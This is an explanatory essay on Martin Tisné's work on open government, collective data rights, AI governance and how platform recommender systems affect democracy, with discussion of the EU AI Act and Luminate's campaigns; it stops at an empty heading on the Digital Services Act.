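# Martin Tisné on AI, Democracy and the Information Ecosystem

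## Martin Tisné's career and the ideas he started from

Martin Tisné is a philanthropy executive who works on the governance of data and artificial intelligence (AI). He leads the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic organisation backed by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and chairs the board of Current AI, which he founded in Paris in February 2025 to support AI that serves the public. He previously ran the data and digital rights work at Luminate, another Omidyar organisation, and before that helped start the Open Government Partnership, through which governments publicly promise reforms. His essays and interviews cover how data collection, online platforms and AI affect democracy, and how the public might gain more control over them.

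Much of this writing concerns the information ecosystem, meaning the media, platforms, algorithms, rules and people through which a society produces, spreads and receives information. When a town council decides to close a school, for example, residents may hear about it from a local reporter, a parents' chat group or a search result. These are all part of the ecosystem, as is the law that requires the council to publish its minutes.

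A platform is an online service, such as YouTube, that mainly carries what other people post or sell. A recommender system is the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees on a platform. For example, it selects the other repair videos that appear beside a video about mending a bicycle. Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads with intent to deceive, such as a forged notice telling voters that their polling station has moved. If a neighbour believes the notice and forwards it, researchers usually call that misinformation, because the neighbour doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

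### The Open Government Partnership

Tisné campaigned against secrecy and corruption before he worked on technology. According to Silicon Flatirons' *Martin Tisné*, a biography from his Luminate years, he co-founded Publish What You Fund, which presses donors to disclose where foreign aid goes, and Integrity Watch Afghanistan, an anti-corruption group. He also founded and ran the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, which brought together the largest funders of open government work.

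The Open Government Partnership grew out of that last post. According to the Partnership's profile page, *Martin Tisné*, he "incubated" it as the Initiative's director, helped to set it up in 2010 and 2011, and was a civil society member of its steering committee until 2016. Other accounts divide the credit differently. Silicon Flatirons describes him as founding it "alongside the Obama White House", while Michael Jarvis, a later head of the Initiative, recalled in Kantor's *Complete Interview with Michael Jarvis* that "we helped someone to work with the White House". All three accounts are consistent with calling Tisné a co-founder.

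The Partnership formally began on 20 September 2011 in New York. According to Wikipedia's *Open Government Partnership*, it aims to secure commitments from national and local governments to open up their work, fight corruption and govern better. A government that joins must write its commitments with civil society, such as campaign groups, charities and professional associations. It publishes them in an action plan, and a reviewer from outside the government later reports on whether it kept them. Typical commitments are to put public contracts online or to open a register of who really owns companies. In Devex's *Inside Open Government Partnership's multicountry drive for transparency*, the Partnership's chief executive described the method as "government and civil society co-creating solutions".

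Membership of the Open Government Partnership rose from eight countries to 70 in the first five years, and members made about 2,250 commitments. Wikipedia's more recent count is 73 national and 150 local members. These figures don't measure how much any government changed. In a post for the Partnership, Tisné himself asked whether governments are more likely to reform before joining or afterwards. He thought the answer would explain much of the Partnership's impact. If governments change their laws in order to qualify, most of the influence comes from the entry conditions. But if the governments that apply had already decided to reform, membership may add little.

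### Four lessons about participation

In 2020 Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament working at Stanford University, interviewed Tisné about his policy paper *The Data Delusion*, which argues that privacy law overlooks harm to groups. She asked whether democracies could set legal standards for technology together. His reply, in Schaake's Q&A, also titled *The Data Delusion*, drew on the Partnership, whose basic principles he said "hold true". He named four:

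- Countries of the global south and the global north should have equal representation.
- Civil society should come in jointly with government from the outset.
- Organisers should seek out and empower reformers inside government, who exist "regardless of who is in power".
- They should "go local" to find innovations.

This is his first model of civic participation, and it depends mainly on the second principle. Groups that are involved from the outset can influence which problems a government takes on, rather than only commenting at the end on a text that officials have more or less settled. The third principle relies on individuals. A sympathetic official can use an international promise to put pressure on reluctant colleagues, and may stay in government longer than the minister who signed it.

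The fourth principle fills a gap in the original design. One of the first letters the new body received came from a Colombian mayor who wanted his city to take part. "We had to turn him down", Tisné recalled in a post for the Open Government Partnership, whose 150 local members joined later.

Tisné told Schaake that the same approach would work for data and AI. He pointed to open data and civic technology in Taiwan, experiments in India with data trusts (bodies that manage data on behalf of the people it concerns) and French legislation on algorithmic accountability. He said he would also build on the work of reformers such as Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister; Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs; and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, who runs a digital rights organisation in Poland. He said such people "need a home" where those who enforce the law could work with those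 who understand the technology. He thought the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a new forum of governments, might become that home, but added that these were early days.

He drew the four principles from his experience as a founder and cited no evaluation of the Partnership to support them. In the same interview he warned that if lawmakers ignored the collective effects of AI, those effects would feed polarisation and strengthen populist regimes, and that authoritarian rulers would exploit harms nobody can see to silence their opponents. This exposes a weakness in the principles, because a voluntary partnership has the least influence over such rulers. Their ministries may well include reformers, but these have little room to act.

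Companies are the other difficulty. The Open Government Partnership's steering committee has seats for governments and civil society organisations, and governments make the promises. Private platforms don't have an electorate or sign action plans. Tisné allowed for this when he said the new AI forum would also have to work with the private sector. By February 2026, in his essay *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI*, published by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, he was calling on states, industry and civil society to build a "non-aligned movement" in AI together.

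### Open data and the first AI fund

Tisné joined Omidyar Network, Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic investment firm, in about 2012. He handled policy and advocacy for its programme on governance and citizen engagement. Sources differ on when he became an investment partner. The Org's *Martin Tisné*, a careers listing, lists him as director of policy until 2016 and then as an investment partner, but OKFestival's *Martin Tisné*, a conference biography from 2014, already lists him as an investment partner.

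His main subject in those years was open data, which anyone may use and republish. *The Business Case for Open Data*, a post on the Open Knowledge Foundation's blog, records that he and the economist Nicholas Gruen presented a report in Canberra on how far open data could help the G20 countries reach their target for economic growth. In another post on the blog, he asked what open data could do for groups that had spent a decade tracing flows of money. Part of his answer was that it "helps us go beyond simply making information available". He was already treating publication as a first step. In the 2020 interview, he listed "realistic sanctions" alongside transparency and public participation, which went well beyond what open-data campaigners usually asked for.

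Tisné's work on AI began with the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which Omidyar Network helped to start in January 2017, well before Luminate campaigned against the large platforms. The fund opened with $27 million. Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each committed $10 million, the Knight Foundation $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each. According to the launch announcement, Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), the fund sought "to advance AI in the public interest" by bringing social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and faith leaders into decisions that engineers and companies were making alone. The announcement's first example of how algorithms were changing daily life was their effect on which news stories people see.

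The first grants followed in July. Omidyar Network (2017) put them at $7.6 million for nine organisations, and the initial subjects were media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. The stated purpose was to strengthen the voice of civil society, yet $5.9 million went to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seven other groups shared the remaining $1.7 million. They included Access Now, which was to help data protection authorities write guidance on Europe's new privacy law, and research centres in Hong Kong and Rio de Janeiro. Another was AI Now, a New York research group studying bias and data collection, which Tisné helped to set up, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Martin Tisné*. The grants all paid for research, guidance and debate rather than for building a public alternative to commercial AI, which became one of Tisné's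 aims only later.

Tisné presented the fund on Cheddar TV, an American business news channel. Luminate's notice of the broadcast, *Martin Tisné Discusses Recently Launched Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund*, describes research on AI "for the public interest" but does not quote him. He was therefore promoting public-interest AI at the start of 2017, but it is harder to know what he meant by the phrase then.

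### Luminate, the AI Collaborative and Current AI

Pierre Omidyar established Luminate in late 2018, according to an article by its chief executive, Stephen King, that Luminate (2019) paid to publish. It took over the governance programme where Tisné already worked. Pierre and Pam Omidyar fund it. APC, a network of internet rights groups, lists Luminate's original fields as civic empowerment, data and digital rights, financial transparency and independent media. Tisné was managing director and later vice president, in charge of data and digital rights, Europe, and policy and advocacy. In 2019 he also joined the AI Council, a panel of experts that advised the British government.

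Luminate's stated purpose has since shifted towards technology. The Omidyar Group earlier described the foundation, in *Luminate*, as wanting people to have "the information, rights, and power to influence the decisions that shape society", including access to trustworthy information. In *What We Do*, the group now describes Luminate as working to ensure "that technology serves our needs and wellbeing".

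Tisné became chief executive of the AI Collaborative in November 2023, according to a short biography published by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris research group. The Collaborative is another initiative of The Omidyar Group, the umbrella for the family's philanthropies and investment firms. The Omidyar Group's *Initiatives & Grants* gives its founding purpose as helping to regulate AI on democratic principles and ensuring that the public has a voice in that regulation. The Group's current list doesn't include the AI Collaborative, but it does include The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest, which aims to help "build, govern, and advance AI in the public interest". This is very probably the same organisation under a new name. If so, it has added building AI to its stated purpose, though that doesn't show whether Tisné himself changed his mind.

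The fortune of one technology founder, Pierre Omidyar, has supported every organisation that employed Tisné full time since about 2012. The Omidyar Group describes its member organisations as operating independently, but the source of Tisné's salary is still relevant to readers of his arguments about concentrated power in technology.

Tisné served as France's special envoy for public-interest AI for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, as Jeremy Kahn reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). At the summit, on 11 February, he launched Current AI with $400 million in commitments from the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google and others. He chairs its board, and its chief executive is Ayah Bdeir, who previously ran AI strategy at Mozilla, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Hoffman,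 a founding donor of the 2017 fund, was among the business figures who endorsed Current AI. Tisné also sits on the board of the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society together. Its *Our Team* page lists him beside executives from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

### The evidence for his views

Tisné has not written a book setting out his position, so an account of it has to draw on sources of very uneven value. His signed essays are the best evidence, because he chose the argument and the words, and the 2026 essay is the best guide to his current views. *The Data Delusion* is his only full policy paper and his most detailed writing on law, but it dates from 2020 and does not cover his views on later AI.

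Interviews come next. Schaake printed Tisné's answers at length, so readers can follow his reasoning. Kahn's article mixes short quotations with paraphrase, and it is sometimes hard to tell Tisné's points from the reporter's explanations, as in the passage on smaller AI models using less energy.

Tisné's statements in press material are less reliably his own words, since press officers commonly draft or edit them for an occasion, but they can still be useful. In Current AI's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), he said, "We've seen the harms of unchecked tech development", publicly linking the new organisation to the concerns of his Luminate years. His signed statement in the summit's press kit, *Public Interest AI*, is closer to an argument. In it he states that the choices AI models inspire "are collective choices" and that society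 must stay in control of them.

Institutional pages are reliable for Tisné's posts and dates only when somebody keeps them current. The Open Government Partnership's profile still lists him at Luminate. The biographies also repeat one another almost word for word, so several of them support a claim that he founded something little better than one would. Institutional pages are weak evidence of his opinions. A mission statement from Luminate or the AI Collaborative records what the organisation wanted to do, and Tisné may have written it, argued against it or simply worked under it.

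## Why individual consent does not protect people from collective harm

Most privacy law lets people decide whether to share their own data. Between December 2018 and May 2021, while he worked at Luminate, Tisné published three essays and a policy paper arguing that this choice protects them poorly, because companies and governments can learn about one person from data about others. His argument has four premises:

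1. Automated systems infer facts about a person from other people's data.
2. Refusing consent therefore doesn't prevent profiling, which means sorting people into groups to predict what they are like or what they will do.
3. The law mostly requires one person to prove harm.
4. The harm that any one person can prove is small.

Tisné concluded that governments should regulate automated decisions directly instead of relying on consent.

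### From a bill of rights to collective action

The earliest essay, *It's time for a Bill of Data Rights*, appeared in *MIT Technology Review* on 14 December 2018. Responding to reformers who wanted people to own their data, Tisné pointed out that someone who keeps all their personal data to themselves still faces inferences that companies draw from everyone else's. He likened data to greenhouse gases, which do no noticeable harm in trace amounts but great damage in bulk (reprinted in Boing Boing, 2018). He proposed rights against unreasonable surveillance, hidden manipulation and unfair discrimination based on data. Two of these rights begin "No person shall" (Tisné, 2018), so courts would probably still have applied them one claimant at a time.

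He developed the comparison in *Data isn't the new oil, it's the new CO2*, an undated essay that quotes the 2018 one. He had been frustrated to hear it suggested on a BBC radio programme that people who give up their privacy online are partly to blame for the result. He replied that people often cannot use a service without consenting. He added that "we are bound by other people's consent", because people who join a platform supply the data used to target those who don't.

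*The Data Delusion*, the July 2020 paper that Schaake edited, added the premises about law and money and proposed legislation. In the last essay, *Collective data rights can stop big tech from obliterating privacy* (May 2021), Tisné called for more class actions, in which many people sue together. He also praised a 2016 French law that lets campaign groups ask how a government algorithm works without first finding a "perfect plaintiff" who can prove harm. According to *Big Tech is trespassing on privacy* in Becker's Hospital Review, his example was Google's purchase of Fitbit, the fitness tracker maker. Google promised not to share wearers' health data with advertisers, but Tisné thought the real value lay in the health predictions Google could build from the combined data.

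The CO2 comparison explains why one person's restraint achieves so little, but it is less helpful as a guide to policy. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the effect of data depends on who analyses it and why. A clinic might use a list of postcodes to decide where to send nurses, and a lender might use the same list to decide whom to refuse. A cap on the total amount of data would restrict both.

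### A person who shares nothing

Suppose 10,000 users of a budgeting app agree to share their payment records, and a lender buys the records. In the past year, 1,000 of these users (10%) missed a loan payment. In one district, 60 of the 200 users (30%) did. Maya lives in that district. She has never used the app, refuses every request for her data and always pays on time. The lender finds her name and address in a public register, assigns her the district's 30% risk and offers her a loan at a higher interest rate.

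Maya's refusal made almost no difference to the estimate. If she had joined and her clean record had been included in the district's average, the estimate would have been 60 out of 201, or 29.9%. Her neighbours' data moved the estimate by 20 percentage points. Refusing may even have hurt her, since she has no record to show the lender that she is an exception.

In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, the economist Maximilian Kasy writes this kind of prediction as Ŷᵢ = Xᵢ · β. Xᵢ is what anyone can see about person i, such as Maya's address. Ŷᵢ is the system's prediction of a sensitive fact about that person, such as whether Maya will miss a payment. β describes how the visible features relate to the sensitive fact, and the lender learns it entirely from other people's data.

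The formula also limits Tisné's claim, because a system needs some X. Without Maya's address, the lender could only give her the 10% average for all users. Tisné therefore exaggerated when he wrote that avoiding Facebook, Twitter or Amazon leaves "just as many data points" for targeting him. Someone who uses fewer services will usually get a cruder prediction, and facts that no visible feature predicts will stay private.

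Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, is a real example on a much larger scale. According to Bits & Bäume's *What Your Data Discloses About Others* (2023), which cites the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, a quarter of a million people shared data, and the firm could then target 800 times as many Americans. Not all of this was statistical inference, because some people who filled in online surveys also gave access to data about their Facebook friends.

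### Meaningless or only insufficient

In the CO2 essay, Tisné wrote that group profiling makes his refusal to consent "meaningless". In the interview he and Schaake gave about the 2020 paper, he called individual privacy "necessary, but not sufficient" as a foundation for regulating AI.

The milder version is easier to defend. Consent can still determine whether a company gets someone's messages, location or medical history, which can make predictions about that person much more accurate. Refusal also works when enough people refuse together. If all 200 app users in Maya's district had withheld their records, the lender would have had no local estimate to apply to her.

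Other scholars reached similar conclusions soon afterwards. Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) argues that individual rights cannot represent or address effects on a whole population, and that democratic bodies need more say over data. Waldman's *Privacy's Rights Trap* (2022) goes further than Tisné and argues that individual rights also do harm, because they make privacy look like each person's responsibility and crowd out stronger reforms. This is a good reason to go beyond consent, but it doesn't show that people would be safer without it.

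### Who can prove harm

*The Data Delusion* distinguishes individual harm from inferred harm. Individual harm comes from data about the person who suffers it, as when an employer rejects an applicant because of their age. Inferred harm affects a person whom a system assigns to a group using other people's data. Tisné gives the example of researchers who used public photographs from an American dating site to develop software for guessing people's sexuality from their faces. The software can harm a stranger whom it labels gay, whether or not the label is correct, even if the people in the photographs suffer nothing. Tisné also describes optimised harm, which comes from a system's goal.

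Tisné thought the law dealt well with individual harm but badly with other kinds of harm. Data protection law assumes a relationship between an organisation and the people whose data it holds. The stranger in his example has no such relationship with the researchers and may never learn about the label.

His main legal example is David Carroll, an American professor of media design. In January 2017 Carroll asked one of the Cambridge Analytica companies for all the data it held on him. Silicon Republic reported that he received basic information and some predictions about his politics, but no explanation of how the company had made them. In March 2018 he sued for a full answer and asked for no money. The companies went into administration within weeks, and Carroll later opposed the administrators' request to become liquidators. He lost in the High Court in April 2019 (*Green v Group Ltd & Ors*).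 The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that he was the only objector, with a claim of about £20,000 among claims of about £800,000. It also notes that the judge found he was pursuing his view of the public interest rather than a creditor's interests.

Tisné cites the ruling, which he calls a failed appeal, to show how hard it is for individuals to get a remedy for collective harm. The ruling is weak evidence for this, because the court was deciding who should wind up an insolvent business. Individual rights also had some effect in this case, as Carroll saw some of the inferences about himself and one of the companies was fined. Privacy International reports in *UK ICO fines Cambridge Analytica for failure to answer subject access request* that the fine, issued in January 2019, was £15,000 for ignoring the data regulator's order to answer him.

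*Lloyd v Google*, which was still pending when Tisné mentioned it in 2020, is a better test. He worried that such cases would "fail to stick" because they depend on individual experiences. Richard Lloyd wanted to sue on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012 to help advertisers target them. The suggested payment of £750 each would have totalled about £3 billion.

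The UK Supreme Court unanimously found for Google on 10 November 2021. Its press summary, *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021), gives two reasons. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, people could claim for financial loss or distress that unlawful use of their data had caused, but not for the unlawful use alone. Lloyd also had to show what Google had done with each person's data, which he had tried to avoid by seeking a uniform sum. The court left open a two-stage route, in which a representative first proves that Google broke the law and individuals then claim separately. It accepted that this would probably cost too much if each person had to prove a loss.

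Tisné was therefore right to worry, at least about compensation under that Act, which Parliament has since replaced. The iPhone users also had a stronger case than Maya would, because Google had allegedly tracked their own phones.

Tisné's premise is less accurate for the law as a whole. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its annual turnover even if no victim can prove a loss. Tisné's complaint was that regulators lacked money and staff. Half of Europe's data protection regulators had five or fewer technical experts. The GDPR also lets countries allow campaign groups to complain without a named victim, but he found that only three of 28 had done so. That improved in November 2020, when the European Parliament approved a measure requiring every member state to permit collective lawsuits. American law has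 a similar gap. Wang (2024) urges courts there to recognise "network harms" when they decide whether a privacy violation has caused substantial injury.

### What one person's data is worth

In *The Data Delusion*, Tisné writes that Facebook earned $10 per daily user in 2018 and made $22 billion in net income. The total matches the net income of $22.1 billion in Facebook (2019). Facebook also reported 1.52 billion daily and 2.32 billion monthly users, which works out at about $14.50 per daily user and $9.50 per monthly user, so he probably used the monthly number. If "income" means revenue, the figure is about $37 per daily user. Revenue per user also varied widely between countries. In the last quarter of 2018, it was $7.37 worldwide, but Digiday put it at $34.86 in the United States and Canada.

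Tisné's inference from the number matters more than the correction. He wrote that the harms an individual can demonstrate are "thus minimal", but a company's profit per user doesn't measure what its users lose. If Maya pays £300 a year more for her loan, she loses £300 a year, however little the lender earned from each of her neighbours' records. Somebody who misses out on a job may lose far more. The main difficulty for people like these is finding out what happened and proving why.

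### Owning data or governing it together

The economist Glen Weyl, the legal scholar Eric Posner and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that people should own their data. In their view, companies take something valuable for nothing, and owners could refuse, set conditions or demand payment. Tisné admitted that the idea was appealing because it suggests "power and control", but objected that one person's data is worth little on its own and that owning it would not make an unfair algorithm fair. Ownership would not have helped Maya, because she had already withheld her data.

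People who own their data have more power when they bargain as a group. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes a hypothetical law that would make large companies negotiate with "data coalitions" before using data about any member. A coalition in Maya's district could have refused the lender. It could also have sold the records and shared the money among its members, leaving Maya with the higher interest rate and no payment. The main weakness of the proposal is that members would be selling information that also affects people outside the coalition.

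Kasy calls such effects data externalities, meaning consequences for people who took no part in the exchange. He shows that protecting each individual can make these effects worse. In his example, employers want to avoid hiring people who will have children or relatives to care for. A technique called differential privacy lets applicants answer questions about their plans with almost no risk that their own answer will affect them. Everyone therefore answers, and the employers learn which visible features predict caring duties. They can then reject likely carers, and the applicants would have been better off if they had all stayed silent. Kasy proposes citizens' councils, chosen at random from the people affected, that would hear from experts and make binding rules about the use of the data.

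The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar agrees that privacy law neglects harm to society, which he calls "data pollution", but he argues in *Why Fear Data* that it also neglects the benefits of shared data. His main example is car insurance that tracks how people drive and charges careful drivers less. In one study he cites, fatal accidents fell by 4.61% after 9% of policyholders switched to such insurance, which implies a fall of about 51% among those who switched. In another, drivers became 30% safer while insurers monitored them. Ben-Shahar estimates that tracking every American car would save 12,000 lives a year, and he would make tracking compulsory. California bans insurers from tracking anything except mileage, even if the driver agrees.

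His estimate may well be too high, because people who volunteer for tracking may respond to it more than others would. But the reasoning is hard for Tisné to reject. If one person's data affects other people, refusing to share it can deny those people a benefit, such as safer roads for pedestrians. Tisné's proposals would make organisations study collective harms, but they don't explain how to weigh those harms against collective benefits.

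### The Public Interest Data Bill

Tisné proposes what he calls "hard accountability", which combines transparency, public participation and enforceable sanctions. *The Data Delusion* ends by outlining a Public Interest Data Bill that would write all three into law.

The transparency provisions of Tisné's bill would require companies and governments to open up the data and source code behind high-risk algorithms. Evidence of unequal effects on different groups would determine which algorithms count as high-risk. The GDPR's rules on automated decision-making cover only significant decisions that a machine makes alone using personal data. Tisné's bill would also cover partly automated decisions, decisions that use no personal data, and small changes to an algorithm that add up. People and organisations could ask how a system had weighed the factors in a particular decision. The data behind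 an algorithm may contain personal records, though, and the outline doesn't explain how to publish that data safely.

Tisné wanted public participation to be "empowered and not merely consultative". Officials who only consult the public can ignore the opinions they receive. He wanted the law to require public input before anyone used an algorithm, and to give people a right to make those in charge justify their decisions. This resembles his principle from the Open Government Partnership that civil society should take part from the outset. He didn't specify who would represent the public or whether they could block a system. Kasy's councils, whose decisions would be binding, are one way to settle both points.

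Under Tisné's outline, regulators could punish organisations that broke the rules, and governments would have to fund the regulators properly. He included the bodies that enforce labour, discrimination and environmental law because he didn't think data protection authorities could police every use of AI. The outline doesn't set any fines.

Before deploying a high-risk algorithm, an organisation would have to publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how the system treats different groups and what collective harm it might cause. It would also have to let the public contribute and repeat the assessment regularly. Maya's lender would have had to disclose in advance how its scores would affect each district, and residents could have challenged the scores without one of them first having to prove a loss.

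In *A new balance for data protection*, a reply published on Luminate's website, Valente and Brito Cruz of the Brazilian research centre InternetLab welcome the collective approach but question its central idea. They ask which values a "public interest" bill would protect: democracy, equality or human dignity. They warn that vague concepts give the state more discretion, especially where business interests can easily capture a government. They point out that Brazil already lets people bring collective claims over consumer and environmental harm, so some countries could build on existing law.

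The objection applies more to the bill's title than to the duties it imposes, since publishing an assessment doesn't depend on anyone's definition of the public interest. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as "high-risk", a "collective harm" or "meaningful" input. A government that wanted to protect a favoured company or its own surveillance system could interpret these terms narrowly.

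### What EU law now contains

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It includes several things that Tisné asked for, usually in a weaker form.

| Tisné's proposal (2020) | The AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell people where automated systems are in use | Organisations must disclose certain AI interactions; in force since August 2026 |
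| Use evidence of unequal effects to decide what is high-risk | The Act lists high-risk uses in eight categories; most duties start in December 2027 |
| Publish an impact assessment before use | Public bodies and some companies must assess effects on fundamental rights before first use, but need not publish the full assessment |
| Open up source code and data | No general duty to publish either |
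| Give the public real influence before use | No general duty |
| Let organisations act without a named victim | Any person or organisation may complain to a regulator |
| Enforce sanctions | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most high-risk rules |

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which are the closest to Tisné's bill. The European Parliament adopted the changes in June 2026, and national governments gave final approval at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Jordan Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that most of these rules will now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties, such as risk management and human oversight, stay the same. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament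 researchers updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act should take full effect.

Some critics wanted a larger retreat, including the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. By contrast, Jeni Tennison, whose advice Tisné acknowledged in his 2020 paper, proposes extending existing impact assessment requirements to cover effects on communities and society.

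## How platforms affect democratic debate

A recommender system can damage democratic debate even when it predicts its users' tastes correctly. In *The Data Delusion*, Tisné calls this optimised harm, because it results from the goal the system is optimised for, such as keeping people watching. He gives the example of YouTube, writing that its algorithm had "concluded" that people prefer content more extreme than what they are viewing, and that it leads them there.

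### From watch time to harm

Tisné doesn't explain what YouTube measures. Three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, had described the system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). In outline, it worked like this:

1. The system recorded what each person watched and searched for, and for how long they watched.
2. From millions of videos it picked a few hundred that people with similar histories had watched.
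3. It estimated how much viewing time each of these would produce if it appeared on the person's screen.
4. It put the highest scores at the top, and the person's response became new data.

Suppose a woman has just watched a candidate's speech on YouTube. The recommendation system predicts a 30% chance that she will click on a fact-check of the speech and that she will watch four minutes if she does, so the expected watch time is 1.2 minutes. For a video claiming that the election is rigged, it predicts a 20% chance of a click and nine minutes of viewing, or 1.8 minutes. The system therefore ranks the rigged-election video first. Nobody at YouTube decided to promote it, and the score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

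YouTube's engineers had chosen to rank videos by watch time because ranking by clicks rewarded videos with misleading titles, which viewers soon stopped watching. YouTube later added measures of viewer satisfaction. In January 2019, 18 months before Tisné's paper, it announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. His example therefore fits the older system better than the one in use when he wrote.

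He took the example from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, a 2018 *New York Times* column, she wrote that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants. Much of her evidence was what YouTube had recommended to her, which shows that the system could behave this way, but not how often it did or whether viewers changed their minds.

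Tisné was especially concerned about people who don't use YouTube. He wrote that its algorithm is "single-mindedly focused on its users" and does not account for its effects on everyone else. Data on watch time doesn't show these effects. For example, if the rigged-election video convinces a few hundred people in a town, some of them may threaten a poll worker who has never opened YouTube. Others may stay home on election day, which affects who governs the whole town.

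For any of this to happen, the system has to change what people see, and that has to change what they believe or do. Researchers have tested both steps and found much stronger evidence for the first.

### What Tisné said about elections

In Schaake and Tisné's 2020 interview, Tisné warned about polarisation and populist regimes as part of a ten-year forecast. He said collective harm would "continue to fuel polarization", which shows he thought this was already happening, though he cited no study. He also said digital technology was already damaging voting rights, among other things. The paper also describes foreign actors who target groups on the moderate right and pull them towards the far right.

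There are few other known statements under Tisné's own name from 2018 to 2023 on elections, political advertising, disinformation or the EU's Digital Services Act. His best-known writing from those years is about data rights. The rights he proposed in 2018 include one against hidden manipulation, which would presumably cover some political targeting.

Tisné had some part in Luminate's work on elections. The Groupe de veille numérique à l'intégrité électorale, a group of French researchers, monitored online manipulation during France's 2022 elections. Its report, *Élections 2022* (2022), thanks Luminate and Reset, a campaign group that Luminate funded, for making the research possible. It names Tisné among six people there but doesn't describe what he did.

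### Luminate's Action Plan

Luminate published much more on these subjects than Tisné did, and the main author was Ben Scott, its director of policy and advocacy. On 9 November 2018, in *Defending democracy from disinformation, polarization, and tribalism*, Scott (2018) presented a draft Digital Democracy Charter for discussion at the Paris Peace Forum, along with a plan to implement it. Luminate's *Action Plan*, a separate, undated document, has nearly the same text and names only Scott, as the contact. He very probably wrote it, at around the same time.

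The plan has two phases. The first deals with "the worst of the symptoms":

- Parties and election offices would get the same protection against cyber-attacks as the electricity grid.
- Every online political advertisement would go into a searchable database and show who had paid for it and why a particular person was seeing it.
- Platforms would have to remove content that was already illegal, under the supervision of judges.

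The second phase covers the data economy, where platforms track people's behaviour, sell advertisers access to their attention and choose content that keeps them online. The plan proposes data rights, stronger competition law, regular audits of algorithms, digital literacy teaching and public money for journalism. This money could go to citizens as vouchers to spend on news organisations they want to support.

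Tisné's diagnosis was similar, but he disagreed with part of the remedy. According to Scott's charter, "the less data we provide, the less precisely we will be targeted", and the plan would give individuals more control over their data. Tisné rejected that reasoning five weeks later in his bill of data rights, so the plan is poor evidence of what he thought.

Luminate's emphasis had changed by October 2021. The foundation's unsigned statement *New evidence of Facebook harms must lead to greater oversight* described toxic content as a symptom of product design and of a business model that depends on engagement, meaning the attention people give to posts. Luminate wanted rules for design features and for how platforms make money, "regardless of what kind of speech it carries". Such rules address optimised harm better than removing illegal posts does, since a false claim about a rigged election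 is often legal.

The foundation's Strategic Initiatives team now does this work, mainly in Europe, through policy, campaigns, partnerships and litigation. Luminate blames algorithms that "optimise for attention" even when this promotes polarising, hateful or untrue content. One of the team's aims is to stop platforms automatically promoting content that is "illegal, harmful, or in violation of a platform's terms of service". Including "harmful" content means somebody has to decide which legal posts are harmful, a judgement about speech that the 2021 statement had tried to avoid.

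### Reset and the Facebook whistleblower

Scott left Luminate to run Reset, which advises governments on regulating platforms. A Politico article quoted in Stanford CIS's *Former Clinton aide seeks to rewrite anti-tech lobbying rulebook* put Reset's funding at up to $10 million a year from Luminate and the Sandler Foundation, an American donor. Evans, in the Daily Caller, attributed the whole amount to Luminate. Reset has since found other backers, including the Packard Foundation, whose *Reset Tech* lists two grants, in 2023 and 2025, totaling $1.2 million.

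In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager there. The following month, according to The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, Politico revealed that Luminate was handling her press and government relations in Europe. Omidyar had also given $150,000 the year before to Whistleblower Aid, which provided her lawyers. Scott was helping her too, and Evans reported that he told Politico his team knew which European lawmakers she should meet. None of these accounts mentions Tisné.

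The journalist Glenn Greenwald, who had co-founded The Intercept with Omidyar's money and later left it, attacked the arrangement in *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*. He described the internet as the last place where dissent could escape control by states and oligarchs, and accused the campaign of trying to end that.

His complaint about the money has some merit. The same fortune funded the group advising lawmakers, Haugen's European press work and the organisation providing her lawyers, so a member of parliament could easily have mistaken one donor's network for several independent voices. In its statement, Luminate praised Haugen's courage and promised to support debate about her evidence, but did not mention handling her press relations. But the documents came from inside Facebook, and their contents don't depend on who paid her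 advisers.

The accusation about dissent is harder to judge. Luminate said it wanted to protect free speech, and Scott's charter would have strictly limited the removal of posts. But the charter also asked platforms to rank "malicious disinformation" lower in people's feeds before it could spread. If officials or companies misjudged which posts fit that description, they could bury legitimate criticism.

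### The Digital Services Act

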